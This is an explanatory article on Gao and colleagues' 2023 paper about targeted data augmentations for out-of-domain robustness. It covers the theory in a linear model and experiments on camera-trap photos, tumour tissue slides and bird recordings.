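# Targeted Augmentations for Out-of-Domain Robustness (Gao, Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023)

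## What problem does the paper address, and what does it propose?

Targeted augmentation is a technique for training machine-learning models to work in places, or on equipment, that supplied none of their training data. Such a change of place or equipment is one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model learns from and the data it later has to handle. Irena Gao and Shiori Sagawa (equal first authors), Pang Wei Koh, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Percy Liang proposed the technique in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2023.

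*Targeted Augmentations for Out-of-Domain Robustness* opens with an example from wildlife conservation. Ecologists use trained models to identify the species in photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. They usually train the model on labelled photographs from cameras already in place, then apply it to cameras they install later. The lighting, angle, vegetation, background and mix of animals all vary from one camera to the next. In *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a standard model scored 47.0 on new photographs from the cameras in its training set and only 31.0 on photographs from other cameras. The score is macro F1, an accuracy measure out of 100 that averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

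Koh and colleagues split their 323 cameras at random, so the training and test cameras should be about equally difficult. Harder test cameras are therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

### Domains and augmentation

Each camera in this example is a domain, meaning a source of data with its own characteristics. A hospital or a microphone can also be a domain. In-domain (ID) testing uses new examples from the training domains, and out-of-domain (OOD) testing uses examples from domains absent from training. The 47.0 is an ID score and the 31.0 is an OOD score. Domain generalization is the task of learning from some domains to perform well on unseen target domains, without any data from them. Domain adaptation is an easier setting in which the developer also has unlabelled data from the target domains, such as unannotated photographs from the new cameras.

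Gao and colleagues make the goal precise by imagining a whole population of domains, such as every spot where an ecologist might put a camera. The training set comes from *D* of them, drawn at random. What the developer wants to keep low is the OOD risk, the model's expected error over the entire population:

$$R^{OOD}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; (x, y))], \qquad P(x,y) = \sum_d P(x, y \mid d)\,P(d)$$

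Here *x* is an input (a photograph), *y* its label (the species), *d* a domain, θ the model, and ℓ a measure of error on one example. Since the risk is an average, a model can fail at a few unusual cameras and still have a low risk. Training and test cameras come from the same population, and the only difficulty is that the model has seen just a few of them. Some earlier theory assumes a harder setting, in which an adversary picks the training domains to be as unhelpful as possible.

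Data augmentation is a common remedy when training data are scarce. The developer makes altered copies of the examples, keeps their labels, and trains on the result. For example, flipping a photograph of a zebra from left to right gives a new image that can still be labeled "zebra." Training without augmentation, which minimizes the average error on the original examples, is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). Researchers developed most of the standard alterations to improve in-domain (ID) performance. Their gains on new domains have often been small and vary from dataset to dataset.

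Some applied researchers had nonetheless found alterations that helped in their own field. In pathology, for instance, software can vary the stain colour on a tissue slide, because hospitals stain their slides differently. Gao and colleagues found no explanation of why such alterations work, and no way to apply the idea to other problems. They present their contribution as that explanation, and they took some of the augmentations from earlier work.

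### Four kinds of feature

The explanation starts by sorting the contents of an input. Of every feature one can ask whether it helps to predict the label across the whole population of domains, and whether it varies from domain to domain. The answers give four kinds:

- **Object features** predict the label and do not vary by domain. A zebra has stripes in front of every camera.
- **Noise features** do neither. The direction in which an animal faces changes from photograph to photograph, but it changes in much the same way everywhere.
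- **Robust domain-dependent features** vary between domains and predict the label across all of them. Habitat is the main example: some cameras overlook dry savanna and others leafy forest, and different species live in each.
- **Spurious domain-dependent features** vary between domains and do not predict the label across all of them. Whether two trees or three stand in the background differs by camera and has no general bearing on the species.

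Gao et al. write an input as $x = f(x_{obj}, x_{noise}, x_{d:robust}, x_{d:spu})$, where *f* is a complicated function that turns the features into pixels. Nobody observes the four parts separately. By these definitions, the best possible predictor would use only the object features $x_{obj}$ and the robust domain-dependent features $x_{d:robust}$.

A feature is "robust" here if its association with the label holds throughout the population of domains, even if it is not causal, as with savanna and elephants. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends heavily on which domains the population includes. Wild African elephants do not live in Guatemala, so a Guatemalan forest is good evidence against an elephant at any camera an ecologist is likely to install. If the population also included cameras in zoos, habitat would be a much weaker guide.

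The same background contains both habitat and irrelevant detail, so a developer who erases the background to remove the detail also loses the habitat.

### Why a useless feature can look useful

A spurious feature is independent of the label across the population, but the two can be correlated in a training set with few domains. Suppose there are three training cameras, and the one overlooking a waterhole where zebras drink also has a fallen log in view. Logs are then correlated with zebras in the training data. Another hundred thousand photographs from the same three cameras would not remove this correlation, because the log and the waterhole would still appear together. Only more cameras, including some with logs in view but no zebras, could remove it.

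A rough calculation shows why the number of cameras matters. Suppose each camera overlooks either savanna or forest, the training set includes both, and a coin toss at each camera decides whether any given background detail is present. With *D* cameras, the chance that a detail matches habitat perfectly (present at every camera in one habitat and at none in the other) is 2/2^*D*. With three cameras that chance is one in four, so about 125 of 500 such details would look like perfect clues to the habitat. With ten cameras, the expected number is about one. The calculation probably understates how many cameras one needs, because real backgrounds are far messier and an imperfect match can also mislead a model.

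A model relies on the log even though the habitat is also in the picture, because a single photograph shows the habitat imperfectly, for instance at night or in fog. The log is a second clue to which camera took the picture, and so to which animals live there, and using it lowers the training error. In effect, the model memorizes its training cameras, including pairings of habitat and detail that hold nowhere else. Those pairings don't help the model at a new camera, and they can make its predictions worse.

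### Three kinds of augmentation

Gao and colleagues classify augmentations by the features they randomize, that is, replace with random draws.

A generic augmentation, such as the left-to-right flip, changes only noise and leaves domain-dependent features alone. The flip can stop a model from memorizing individual photographs, but the log is still there in the mirror image.

A domain-invariant augmentation randomizes all domain-dependent features. For example, one could cut the zebra out and paste it onto a background from any camera in the training set. Neither the log nor the savanna would then help the model recognize zebras.

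A targeted augmentation randomizes the spurious domain-dependent features and preserves the robust ones. For a photo of a zebra, this means pasting the animal only onto backgrounds from a similar habitat, so that the logs and trees vary but the savanna remains.

| Feature | Generic | Domain-invariant | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (stripes) | kept | kept | kept |
| Noise (direction the animal faces) | randomized | kept | kept |
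| Robust domain-dependent (habitat) | kept | randomized | kept |
| Spurious domain-dependent (fallen log) | kept | randomized | randomized |

Gao et al. propose targeted augmentations and prove, for a simple linear model, that these can reach low OOD error with fewer training domains. Designing them requires knowing which features are spurious. With only a few cameras, the log and the savanna may track the label equally well, and an ecologist can tell which will continue to do so, but this can't be determined from the training data alone. Targeted augmentation is therefore best understood as a way to add outside knowledge to the training set.

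This departs from most earlier work on domain generalization, which tried to keep only domain-independent features. One well-known family of methods, for example, penalizes a model if a second classifier can predict an example's domain from the model's internal features. This caution has some appeal, since a feature that changes between the training domains may well change again in a new domain.

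The authors reply that the animal's appearance alone is often not enough to identify the species. Many camera-trap photographs are dark or blurred, and in many others the animal is far away, camouflaged or half hidden behind a branch. In some, even a human annotator would struggle to see it. The dataset has 182 classes, and knowing the habitat rules out a large share of them before the model has recognized any of the animal's features.

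One objection is that a model that relies on habitat will perform worst when an animal appears somewhere its species has not lived before, and conservationists may be especially interested in such cases. Gao and colleagues answer that camera traps photograph wild animals where they normally live, so a shift as drastic as swapping the animals of Kenya and Guatemala is improbable, and guarding against it can reduce accuracy on the ordinary shift from one camera to another. This seems right if the aim is average accuracy, as they define it, but it is less reassuring for a survey meant to detect species moving into new areas.

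### Koh's earlier work

Several of these ideas go back to Koh's earlier work with some of the same co-authors. In 2017 Koh and Liang used influence functions, a tool from statistics, to estimate how a model's prediction would change if a particular training example were removed. Koh also studied data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to a training set. Both projects were about how training data shape a model, but neither addressed entirely new domains.

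Sagawa and Koh, as equal first authors, then worked with Hashimoto and Liang on *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They studied group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the error on whichever training group has the highest error. One test used pictures of birds that they had placed on water or land backgrounds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. Minimizing the average error gave 97.3% accuracy overall but 60.0% on the worst group. Group DRO, with training stopped early, raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%. But the method can be used only when the groups are known in advance, and it protects only against new mixtures of those groups, not against a new group such as images from a new camera. The backgrounds in this test were also misleading by design, so it could not show what a model loses by ignoring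 an informative background.

The WILDS benchmark of 2020–21 moved to distribution shifts from real applications. Its ten datasets include the camera traps, tissue slides from different hospitals, and satellite images from different years. Performance fell out of domain on all ten. Koh and colleagues tried three existing remedies, including group DRO, but on the datasets with unseen domains these generally did no better than ERM. On the camera traps, the best remedy scored 32.8, compared with 31.0 for ERM and 23.9 for group DRO.

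*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets, to test whether more data would close the gap even without labels. Most methods that used these examples still failed to beat ERM, although two did well on the tissue slides and satellite images. On the tissue slides, augmentation without any unlabelled data raised OOD accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%. The augmentation included random changes of colour, which imitate differences in staining between hospitals. In the terms of the 2023 paper, a general-purpose technique had happened to randomize a spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues called for better augmentations, particularly for data other than photographs, but had no general rule for designing them.

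Finally, we need a way to tell whether a method helps with new domains in particular or produces a better model overall. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which Sagawa, Koh and Liang co-wrote, evaluated more than 3,000 models. On many datasets, ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy almost perfectly, and the models fell on a straight line once both axes were rescaled. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along that line. The camera trap data showed such a trend too, though models first trained on a large general collection of photographs followed a different line from the others. The tissue slides showed no such trend, and models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital.

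Effective robustness, a term Miller and colleagues take from earlier work by Taori, is how far a model's OOD score is above this line. Suppose that models with an ID score of 60 typically score 40 OOD, and that those with 65 typically score 44. A method that raises a model's ID score from 60 to 65 and its OOD score from 40 to 44 has improved the model but added no effective robustness, because 44 is the typical OOD score for a model with an ID score of 65. A method that raises the OOD score to 44 while the ID score stays at 60 has added four points of effective robustness.

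Effective robustness means little without the raw OOD score, because replacing a share of a good model's answers with random guesses can lift it above the line while lowering both its in-domain and OOD scores. The measure also depends on the line sloping upward, and Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can turn the correlation negative. Miller and colleagues left open whether any deliberate intervention could beat the ERM trend, and Gao and colleagues test targeted augmentation against that trend on the camera traps.

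## Why should randomizing only some features need fewer training domains?

Gao and colleagues develop their theory for linear regression, where the label is a number and the prediction is a weighted sum of the input features. This setting is far simpler than recognizing animals in photographs, but it lets them calculate how each kind of augmentation affects the error as the number of training domains grows.

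### The linear model

Each domain *d* has a fixed list of attributes, $\mu^{(d)}$. The robust attributes correspond to habitat and the spurious ones to incidental background details. Each attribute is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². The model never observes the attributes themselves. In each example it sees them with fresh noise of variance σ² added:

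$$x_{d:robust} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu^{(d)}_{robust}, \sigma^2 I), \qquad x_{d:spu} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu^{(d)}_{spu}, \sigma^2 I)$$

$$y = \beta_{obj}^\top x_{obj} + \beta_{robust}^\top \mu^{(d)}_{robust} + \varepsilon$$

The label *y* depends on the object features and the robust attributes, with true weights β and random error ε, but not on the spurious attributes. The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² measures how distinct the domains are. Gao and colleagues assume it is above 1, so that examples from the same domain tend to resemble each other more than they resemble examples from other domains. There are $p_{robust}$ robust attributes and $p_{spu}$ spurious ones, $p_{dom}$ in total.

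The robust attributes are constant within a domain, so only comparisons between domains show how they affect the label. The sample size for estimating that effect is therefore effectively *D*, the number of training domains.

A simple example shows what goes wrong when *D* is small. Suppose there is a single training domain, with one robust attribute and one spurious attribute that both equal 1. The label equals the robust attribute, so it is also 1, and σ² is 0.1. Even with unlimited examples from this domain, least squares gives each of the two features a weight of 0.476, because they appear to be noisy readings of the same number and averaging them reduces the noise. In a new domain where the robust attribute is 1 and the spurious one is −1, the two contributions cancel, and the average prediction is 0 instead of 1.

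Now suppose the developer replaces the spurious feature with random draws during training. The weight on the spurious feature falls to zero, and the weight on the robust feature rises to 0.909. The average prediction in the new domain is then 0.909, which is below 1 only because least squares puts less weight on a noisy feature.

### The four theorems

The theorems assume unlimited examples from each training domain, so that any remaining error comes from having too few domains. They concern the expected excess OOD risk, meaning the average squared error on new domains minus that of the best possible linear model. One quantity appears in all the results:

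$$K = \frac{\tau^2 \gamma^2 \|\beta_{robust}\|^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

Here $\|\beta_{robust}\|^2$ is the sum of the squared true weights on the robust attributes. *K* is the price of ignoring the domain-dependent features altogether.

Theorem 1 shows that without augmentation, if the number of training domains *D* is below $p_{dom}$, the excess risk is at least $K(1 - D/p_{dom})$. The attributes of *D* domains span at most *D* of the $p_{dom}$ directions in which domains can differ. The data contain no information about the other directions, so least squares gives them no weight. Because the attributes vary equally in all directions, the missing directions contain, on average, a share $1 - D/p_{dom}$ of the squared length of the true weights. The bound includes only this loss, not any error in the directions that the training domains cover.

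Generic augmentation has the same bound. With unlimited data the model has already learned to ignore the noise features, so randomizing them changes nothing.

With domain-invariant augmentation, the excess risk is exactly *K* for any number of training domains *D* (Theorem 4). The augmentation randomizes all the domain-dependent features, so none of them predicts the training labels and the model gives them all zero weight. Adding domains cannot reduce the risk, because the augmentation removes any information about habitat that they would provide.

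**Targeted augmentation.** The spurious features get zero weight, so the model has to learn only the $p_{robust}$ robust weights. Theorem 2 assumes γ² > 1 and lets one choose any number *r* between 0 and 1. If $D > 2(p_{robust}+2)\log(4Dp_{robust})/(1-r)^2$, the excess risk is at most

$$K\left(\frac{1}{D} + \frac{2\,(p_{robust}+2)\log(4Dp_{robust})}{D\,(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$$

A larger *r* gives a tighter bound but requires more domains. With enough domains, the observed spread of the robust attributes is close to their true spread τ² in every direction, and the proof uses this to show that the learned weights are close to the best ones. The number of spurious attributes does not appear in the bound, which shrinks in proportion to log *D*/*D*.

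That is faster than general theory guarantees. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) gives a guarantee for ordinary training in which the excess risk shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of domains, and suggests that much better rates would need specific assumptions about how the data are generated. Gao and colleagues make such assumptions: normal distributions, a linear model of the label, and a developer who knows which features are spurious.

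The settings of the paper's simulations show the size of the difference. They have σ² = 0.1, τ² = 1, five robust attributes and 500 spurious ones. If the robust weights have a squared length of 1, *K* is 10/11, or about 0.91. With 250 training domains the results are:

| Training | Excess OOD risk | Value at *D* = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaugmented or generic | at least $K(1 - D/p_{dom})$ | at least 0.46 |
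| Domain-invariant | exactly *K* | 0.91 |
| Targeted | at most the bound in Theorem 2 | at most about 0.03 |

The robust attributes contribute a variance of 1 to the label. Even the best linear model fails to explain 0.09 of this because its inputs are noisy measurements of the attributes, and the domain-invariant model explains none of it.

Theorem 3 combines the first two results to prove that targeted augmentation has a lower expected OOD risk than unaugmented training. With these settings, it applies only when *D* is from 240 to 311. It also requires that few attributes be robust, and no value of *D* meets its conditions if more than six of the 505 attributes are.

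These limits come mostly from simplifications in the proof. Putting the same numbers directly into Theorems 1 and 2 guarantees an advantage for 111 to 500 domains. Lemma 5 as printed also mistakenly omits a factor of $D \cdot p_{dom}$ on its left side, but restoring it doesn't change the sign of the result, so the theorem still holds.

A more serious limit is that Theorem 2 applies only with at least 29 training domains, even for one robust attribute. Two of the paper's three real datasets have fewer (nine microphones in one and three hospitals in the other). The argument behind Theorem 1 also applies to the robust attributes alone. With three domains and five robust attributes, it implies an excess risk of at least 0.36 even after perfect targeted augmentation. So the theory explains why the technique should help in such cases but does not predict a low error.

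### The simulations

Gao and colleagues then simulated the same model with limited data, using ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large weights. They added 500 noise features, varied the number of training domains up to 1,000, and tested each model on 1,000 new domains. The total number of examples was either 100,000 or 5,000. With 250 domains, that is 400 or 20 examples per domain.

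With 100,000 examples, the results followed the theory. Without augmentation, OOD error was high and fell slowly as the number of domains grew, and generic augmentation did not improve on this. Domain-invariant augmentation had high error throughout. Targeted augmentation had much lower error, including at numbers of domains well outside the range Theorem 3 covers.

With 5,000 examples, generic augmentation lowered the error both in-domain and OOD by keeping the model from memorizing individual examples. The improvement was still much smaller than that from targeted augmentation at any *D* below 1,000. The paper's abstract says that generic and domain-invariant augmentations "both perform poorly OOD". For generic augmentation, this means that it does worse than targeted augmentation, not that it never helps. Developers with few examples per domain have good reason to use both generic and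 targeted augmentation.

Domain-invariant augmentation also looked better in the smaller simulation, where it beat unaugmented training and generic augmentation when there were few domains but fell behind them when there were more. The formulas in the proof of Theorem 1 imply that, with unlimited data and γ² above 1, the unaugmented model never has a higher OOD risk than the domain-invariant one. Domain-invariant augmentation probably did better with few domains because a model with few examples overfits the domain-dependent features so badly that it would do better without them.

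When there were few training domains, targeted augmentation had slightly higher in-domain error than unaugmented training, because memorizing the spurious features helps on the domains where the model learned them.

### What if the augmentation is imperfect?

The theorems assume that the developer randomizes every spurious feature and no robust one. Real augmentations will miss some spurious features and randomize some robust ones. The paper does not analyse these errors, but one can infer from its formulas how much each would hurt performance.

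Suppose first that the augmentation misses *k* of the spurious attributes. The problem is then the original one with $p_{robust} + k$ attributes in place of $p_{dom}$, and Theorem 1 gives an excess risk of at least $K(1 - D/(p_{robust}+k))$ whenever *D* is below $p_{robust} + k$. The developer needs more domains, but enough of them will still bring the excess risk down to zero.

The exact expression in the proof, together with a standard approximation for large random matrices, gives an estimate of the loss. In the example with 250 domains, the excess risk is about 0.0002 with perfect augmentation, far below the guaranteed bound of 0.03. It is about 0.01 if the augmentation misses 100 of the 500 spurious features, 0.21 if it misses 300, and 0.46 if it misses all of them. An augmentation that randomizes most of the spurious features therefore gets nearly all the benefit, as long as the number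 it misses is well below the number of domains.

Suppose instead that the augmentation randomizes some of the robust attributes by mistake. The model gives these zero weight, just as it would under domain-invariant augmentation. If $\beta_{lost}$ denotes the true weights on those attributes, the added excess risk is

$$\frac{\tau^2 \gamma^2 \|\beta_{lost}\|^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

This expression does not contain *D*, so adding training domains cannot make up the loss. If the five robust attributes matter equally, the loss from randomizing one of them is about 0.18. At 250 domains, that equals the loss from leaving 280 of the 500 spurious attributes unrandomized. A developer who is unsure whether a feature is spurious and expects to collect data from many more domains should therefore lean towards not randomizing it. With few domains, the choice is less clear and depends on how many doubtful features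 there are and how much they are likely to matter.

### Random and adversarial domains

All these results assume that domains are drawn at random, which much of the earlier theory did not. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied IRM, a method that looks for features on which the same predictor is optimal in every training domain. In their model, some features have a fixed relationship with the label, while others have one that can change from domain to domain and even reverse. They aim for the lowest risk in the worst possible domain, not the lowest average risk. The best predictor by that standard ignores the changeable features, even when they are informative. In the linear case, IRM finds this predictor only if there are more training domains than changeable feature dimensions.

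Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, studied adversarial test domains, each of which copies a training domain but reverses the relationship between the spurious features and the label. They showed that if there are no more training domains than spurious dimensions, ordinary training can do no better than chance on these test domains. Their method repeatedly discards features whose distribution, for a given label, differs between domains. The number of domains it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious dimensions, and it doesn't require knowing in advance which features are spurious.

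Under either assumption, ordinary training does poorly when there are fewer domains than misleading dimensions, but the remedies differ. The distribution of habitats also differs between cameras, so a method like that of Chen and colleagues would probably discard habitat along with the fallen logs. That would be right if the relationship between habitat and species could reverse at the next camera, but if the relationship holds across the population, discarding habitat incurs the full *K*. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) describes the same division in the wider field, between researchers who aim for good average performance and use every informative feature, and those who aim for robustness in the worst case and use only the stable ones.

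The random model seems more realistic than the other for camera traps, and the benchmark satisfies it by design because it splits cameras at random. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, also argue that many real shifts arise from numerous small, random changes, and discuss empirical evidence for this. The assumption can still fail, for example when an ecologist extends a survey to a new country. The new cameras are then not a random draw from the old population, so the theorems do not cover them.

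Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, also treat domains as random draws. They bound the gap between the training error and the average error on new domains, and the bound depends partly on how similar the domains look in the model's internal features. However, a small gap does not imply a low error. In the linear model, domain-invariant augmentation has the same high expected error in-domain and OOD. Gao and colleagues' theorems use excess risk, which reflects this high error.

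Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) point out in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that an average error of 0.25 could mean no errors in three quarters of the domains and nothing but errors in the rest. They therefore ask how many randomly drawn domains a learner needs to reach a reasonably low error on nearly every domain, rather than just on average. Their answer depends on how the available models interact with the family of domains, and they assume only that some model does reasonably well on all the domains. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) describes a similar approach, which trains models to perform well with high probability over domains.

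In the linear model, the distinction matters little. The part of the error that varies between domains is the square of a normally distributed quantity, so it is less than four times its average in 95% of domains. A method that makes the average small therefore makes this part of the error small in almost every domain. Real domains may not follow this pattern, so a developer who cares about each hospital would have to check them one by one.

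## How were the augmentations built, and how much did they help?

Gao and colleagues tested targeted augmentations on camera-trap photographs, tissue slides and bird recordings. For each dataset, they used knowledge of the field to judge which features were spurious, then chose an augmentation to randomize them.

### Camera traps

The camera-trap dataset, iWildCam, has 129,809 training photographs from 243 cameras. The augmentation, Copy-Paste (Same Y), randomizes background details but roughly preserves habitat, by moving animals only between cameras that have recorded the same species (*y* is the species label). It treats each photograph as follows:

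1. If the photograph contains no animal, leave it unchanged.
2. Otherwise, cut out the animal along its outline.
3. Find all the empty photographs from training cameras that have recorded this species.
4. Pick one at random, paste the animal onto it, and keep the label.

Wind and moving branches also trigger the cameras, so 48,021 of the training images are empty. The animal outlines came with the dataset. Beery and colleagues had produced them automatically, using one model to find the animal and another to trace its shape. The program alters each image with a probability that Gao and colleagues tuned between 50% and 90%, so training also includes some unaltered images.

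The species records roughly indicate habitat, since two cameras that have both photographed zebras probably both overlook savanna. But the rule only partly randomizes backgrounds. If only one training camera has recorded a species, the program can paste that species only onto empty photographs from the same camera, so a fallen log in that camera's view remains correlated with the species.

### Tissue slides

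Camelyon17 consists of small patches from microscope images of lymph-node tissue, and the model must decide whether a patch contains a tumour. The training patches come from three hospitals. Stain colour is the spurious feature. Tumour and normal patches in the training data differ in average colour, so a model can use a simple colour threshold that fails at other hospitals. Recognizing the hospital doesn't by itself help the model, because tumours are equally common in the patches from every hospital.

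The robust features are aspects of the tissue related to the stage of the cancer, such as the shapes of the cells. At two of the training hospitals most patients had earlier-stage cancer, while nearly half of those at the third had later-stage cancer. Cell shapes therefore vary between hospitals, but a pathologist would also look at them to find a tumour.

The augmentation, Stain Color Jitter, comes from work by Tellez and colleagues in 2018. Dyes absorb light, and the logarithm of a pixel's brightness shows roughly how much dye is present. If *x* is a pixel's red, green and blue values, and *M* is a fixed matrix describing how strongly each dye absorbs each colour, the program first estimates the amounts of dye, *S*, and then changes them:

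$$S = -\log(x + \epsilon)\,M^{-1}, \qquad x' = \exp[-(\alpha S + \beta)M] - \epsilon$$

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. The factor α is a random number between 1 − *s* and 1 + *s*, and the shift β is a random number between −*s* and *s*. Gao and colleagues tuned the strength *s* between 0.05 and 0.1, so α changes the amounts of dye by at most 10%. The cells keep their shapes and positions.

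### Bird recordings

Gao and colleagues assembled the third dataset, BirdCalls, from long recordings that other researchers had published. Experts had drawn boxes around the bird calls to mark their timing and pitch. The dataset has 4,897 five-second clips, each containing one of 31 species or no bird. The clips come from 12 microphones in the northeastern United States, the southwestern Amazon basin and Hawaii. Nine microphones supply the 2,089 training clips, and the other three supply the 724 OOD test clips.

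To check whether recordings from the three test microphones were simply harder to classify, Gao et al. trained a model on 365 clips from those microphones. It scored 51.9 macro F1 on other clips from the same microphones, compared with 23.9 for a model trained on clips from the original nine. The test recordings are therefore usable, and the change of microphone causes the difficulty. Part of the gap probably arises because the first model learned which birds live near the test microphones.

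The spurious features are low-level noise and the microphone's gain, or recording level. The robust features are sounds that indicate habitat, such as insects that live only in the Amazon basin. Few bird species in the dataset occur in more than one region, so these sounds considerably narrow the range of possible species.

The model receives each clip as a spectrogram, an image with time on one axis and pitch on the other. The augmentation, Copy-Paste + Jitter (Region), cuts out the box around a call and pastes it onto a bird-free clip from the same region. It then randomly varies the spectrogram's colours to imitate changes in gain.

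### The main results

For iWildCam, Gao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, and for BirdCalls a smaller network called EfficientNet-B0. Both networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. For Camelyon17, they trained a DenseNet-121 from scratch. They used ten tuning runs for each method. The table gives averages and standard errors over five final runs for iWildCam and 20 for each of the other datasets.

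| Dataset and measure | Unaugmented | Best baseline | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, OOD macro F1 | 30.2 ± 0.3 | 33.3 ± 0.2 (RandAugment) | 36.5 ± 0.4 |
| Camelyon17, OOD accuracy (%) | 65.2 ± 2.6 | 75.3 ± 1.7 (RandAugment) | 90.5 ± 0.9 |
| BirdCalls, OOD macro F1 | 27.8 ± 1.2 | 31.8 ± 1.2 (frequency filters) | 37.8 ± 1.0 |

RandAugment applies randomly chosen edits, such as rotations and changes of contrast. The frequency filters remove the high or low pitches from a clip.

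Targeted augmentation performed best on all three datasets, by margins much larger than the variation between runs. The gains on Camelyon17 and BirdCalls also exceed what the theory guarantees for so few training domains. But the standard errors measure only the randomness of training. Camelyon17 has one test hospital and BirdCalls has three test microphones, so the size of the gain could be quite different at other hospitals or microphones.

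Many of the baselines did worse than no augmentation at all:

- **iWildCam:** LISA (29.6), MixUp (28.9), CDAN (28.6), CutMix (28.4) and IRM (27.8).
- **Camelyon17:** DANN (64.5), IRM (62.4), DeepCORAL (62.3) and CutMix (60.9).
- **BirdCalls:** DeepCORAL (27.7), CDAN (27.0), MixUp (26.3), colour jitter alone (26.1) and SpecAugment (22.8).

MixUp blends two examples, CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, and SpecAugment blanks out parts of a spectrogram. These augmentations can damage the object, for example by mixing the cells of two patches. LISA applies MixUp or CutMix to examples of the same class from different domains. DANN, CDAN and DeepCORAL are designed to make the model's internal features similar across domains. IRM, which Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed, is also designed for invariance.

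Several of these shortfalls are within the noise, including all four on Camelyon17. The shortfalls are clear for SpecAugment on BirdCalls and, on iWildCam, for every method except LISA. Of the methods that aim for invariance, only LISA clearly beat unaugmented training, and only on Camelyon17, where it reached 73.6%. This fits the theory that discarding informative features can hurt performance, but it is weak evidence because these methods could also fail for other reasons, such as being hard to train.

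### Did the models become more robust, or just better?

On iWildCam, Gao and colleagues compared their models' scores with the trend line that Miller and colleagues fitted to many other models. Copy-Paste (Same Y) was above the line, so it added effective robustness. The generic augmentations moved models along the line. The methods that aim for invariance were also above the line, but mostly because their in-domain scores had fallen. IRM, for example, scored 39.4 in-domain, compared with 46.5 for unaugmented training.

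Part of the gain from Copy-Paste came with a better model overall, since its in-domain score also rose, from 46.5 to 50.2. RandAugment gained 2.4 points in-domain and 3.1 OOD. At that rate, Copy-Paste's 3.7-point in-domain gain would bring about 4.8 points OOD. The actual OOD gain was 6.3, which leaves about 1.5 points of effective robustness. This estimate is very rough, and using the rate for Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, instead of RandAugment's leaves almost no effective robustness.

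Neither of the other datasets has such a trend line. On Camelyon17, though, RandAugment was within two points of the targeted augmentation in-domain (94.9% against 96.7%) but 15 points behind at the new hospital. The targeted augmentation is unlikely to have gained a lead that large just by making the model better overall.

### How much does preserving habitat add?

To test whether the augmentations should preserve habitat, Gao and colleagues repeated the iWildCam and BirdCalls experiments with pasting that ignored it. They pasted animals onto empty photographs from any training camera, and bird calls onto birdless clips from any region.

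| Training | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | BirdCalls ID | BirdCalls OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaugmented | 46.5 | 30.2 | 70.0 | 27.8 |
| Pasting anywhere | 47.1 | 34.7 | 76.0 | 33.7 |
| Pasting within similar habitat | 50.2 | 36.5 | 75.6 | 37.8 |

Randomizing backgrounds without regard to habitat produced most of the improvement, 4.5 of the 6.3 points on iWildCam and 5.9 of the 10.0 on BirdCalls. Preserving habitat added the other 1.8 and 4.1 points. Both additions are nearly three times their standard errors, so they are probably real. A developer with no information about habitat could still beat every baseline on both datasets by pasting onto random backgrounds.

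This seems to conflict with the theory, in which randomizing all the domain-dependent features never beats unaugmented training when data are unlimited. But it did beat unaugmented training in the paper's simulations with few examples, and BirdCalls has only about 230 training clips per microphone. The experiment also doesn't remove habitat completely, because the program leaves 10% to 50% of the training examples unaltered, with the animals and birds in their real surroundings. A model that could learn nothing about habitat would probably score lower, so the 1.8 and 4.1 points may understate how much habitat helps.

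The in-domain scores suggest that preserving habitat helped in different ways on the two datasets. On iWildCam, pasting animals onto any background barely changed the in-domain score, so its OOD gain was almost entirely effective robustness. Preserving habitat then raised the in-domain score by 3.1 points and the OOD score by 1.8, as one would expect if habitat is useful at both old and new cameras. On BirdCalls, preserving habitat helped only at new microphones. The in-domain score fell slightly, from 76.0 to 75.6, although the paper's appendix says that both scores improved.

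Gao and colleagues also checked whether shared species are a good guide to habitat. They used approximate coordinates to work out each camera's country, and pasted animals only onto backgrounds from the same country. This scored 36.7 OOD, almost the same as the species rule's 36.5, and they conclude that the species rule preserves geographic habitat. The check was fairly loose, because about half of the locations had no coordinates and were grouped as one "unknown country", so an animal could be pasted onto a background from another continent. The result still suggests that the exact rule matters little, so a developer who knows roughly where the cameras are could do without the species records.

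There is no comparable experiment for Camelyon17, so the result there shows only that randomizing the stain helps, not that preserving the stage-related features matters. Camelyon17 is also the easiest of the three cases, because the program can change the colour without altering the cells.

### Larger pretrained models

Gao and colleagues then applied two of the augmentations to CLIP ViT-L/14, a much larger model that OpenAI had trained on images paired with text. They fine-tuned it (continued its training) on each dataset and averaged the results of five runs.

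| Dataset | Unaugmented OOD | Targeted OOD |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 43.5 ± 0.7 | 45.5 ± 0.3 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy (%) | 96.0 ± 0.2 | 97.1 ± 0.0 |

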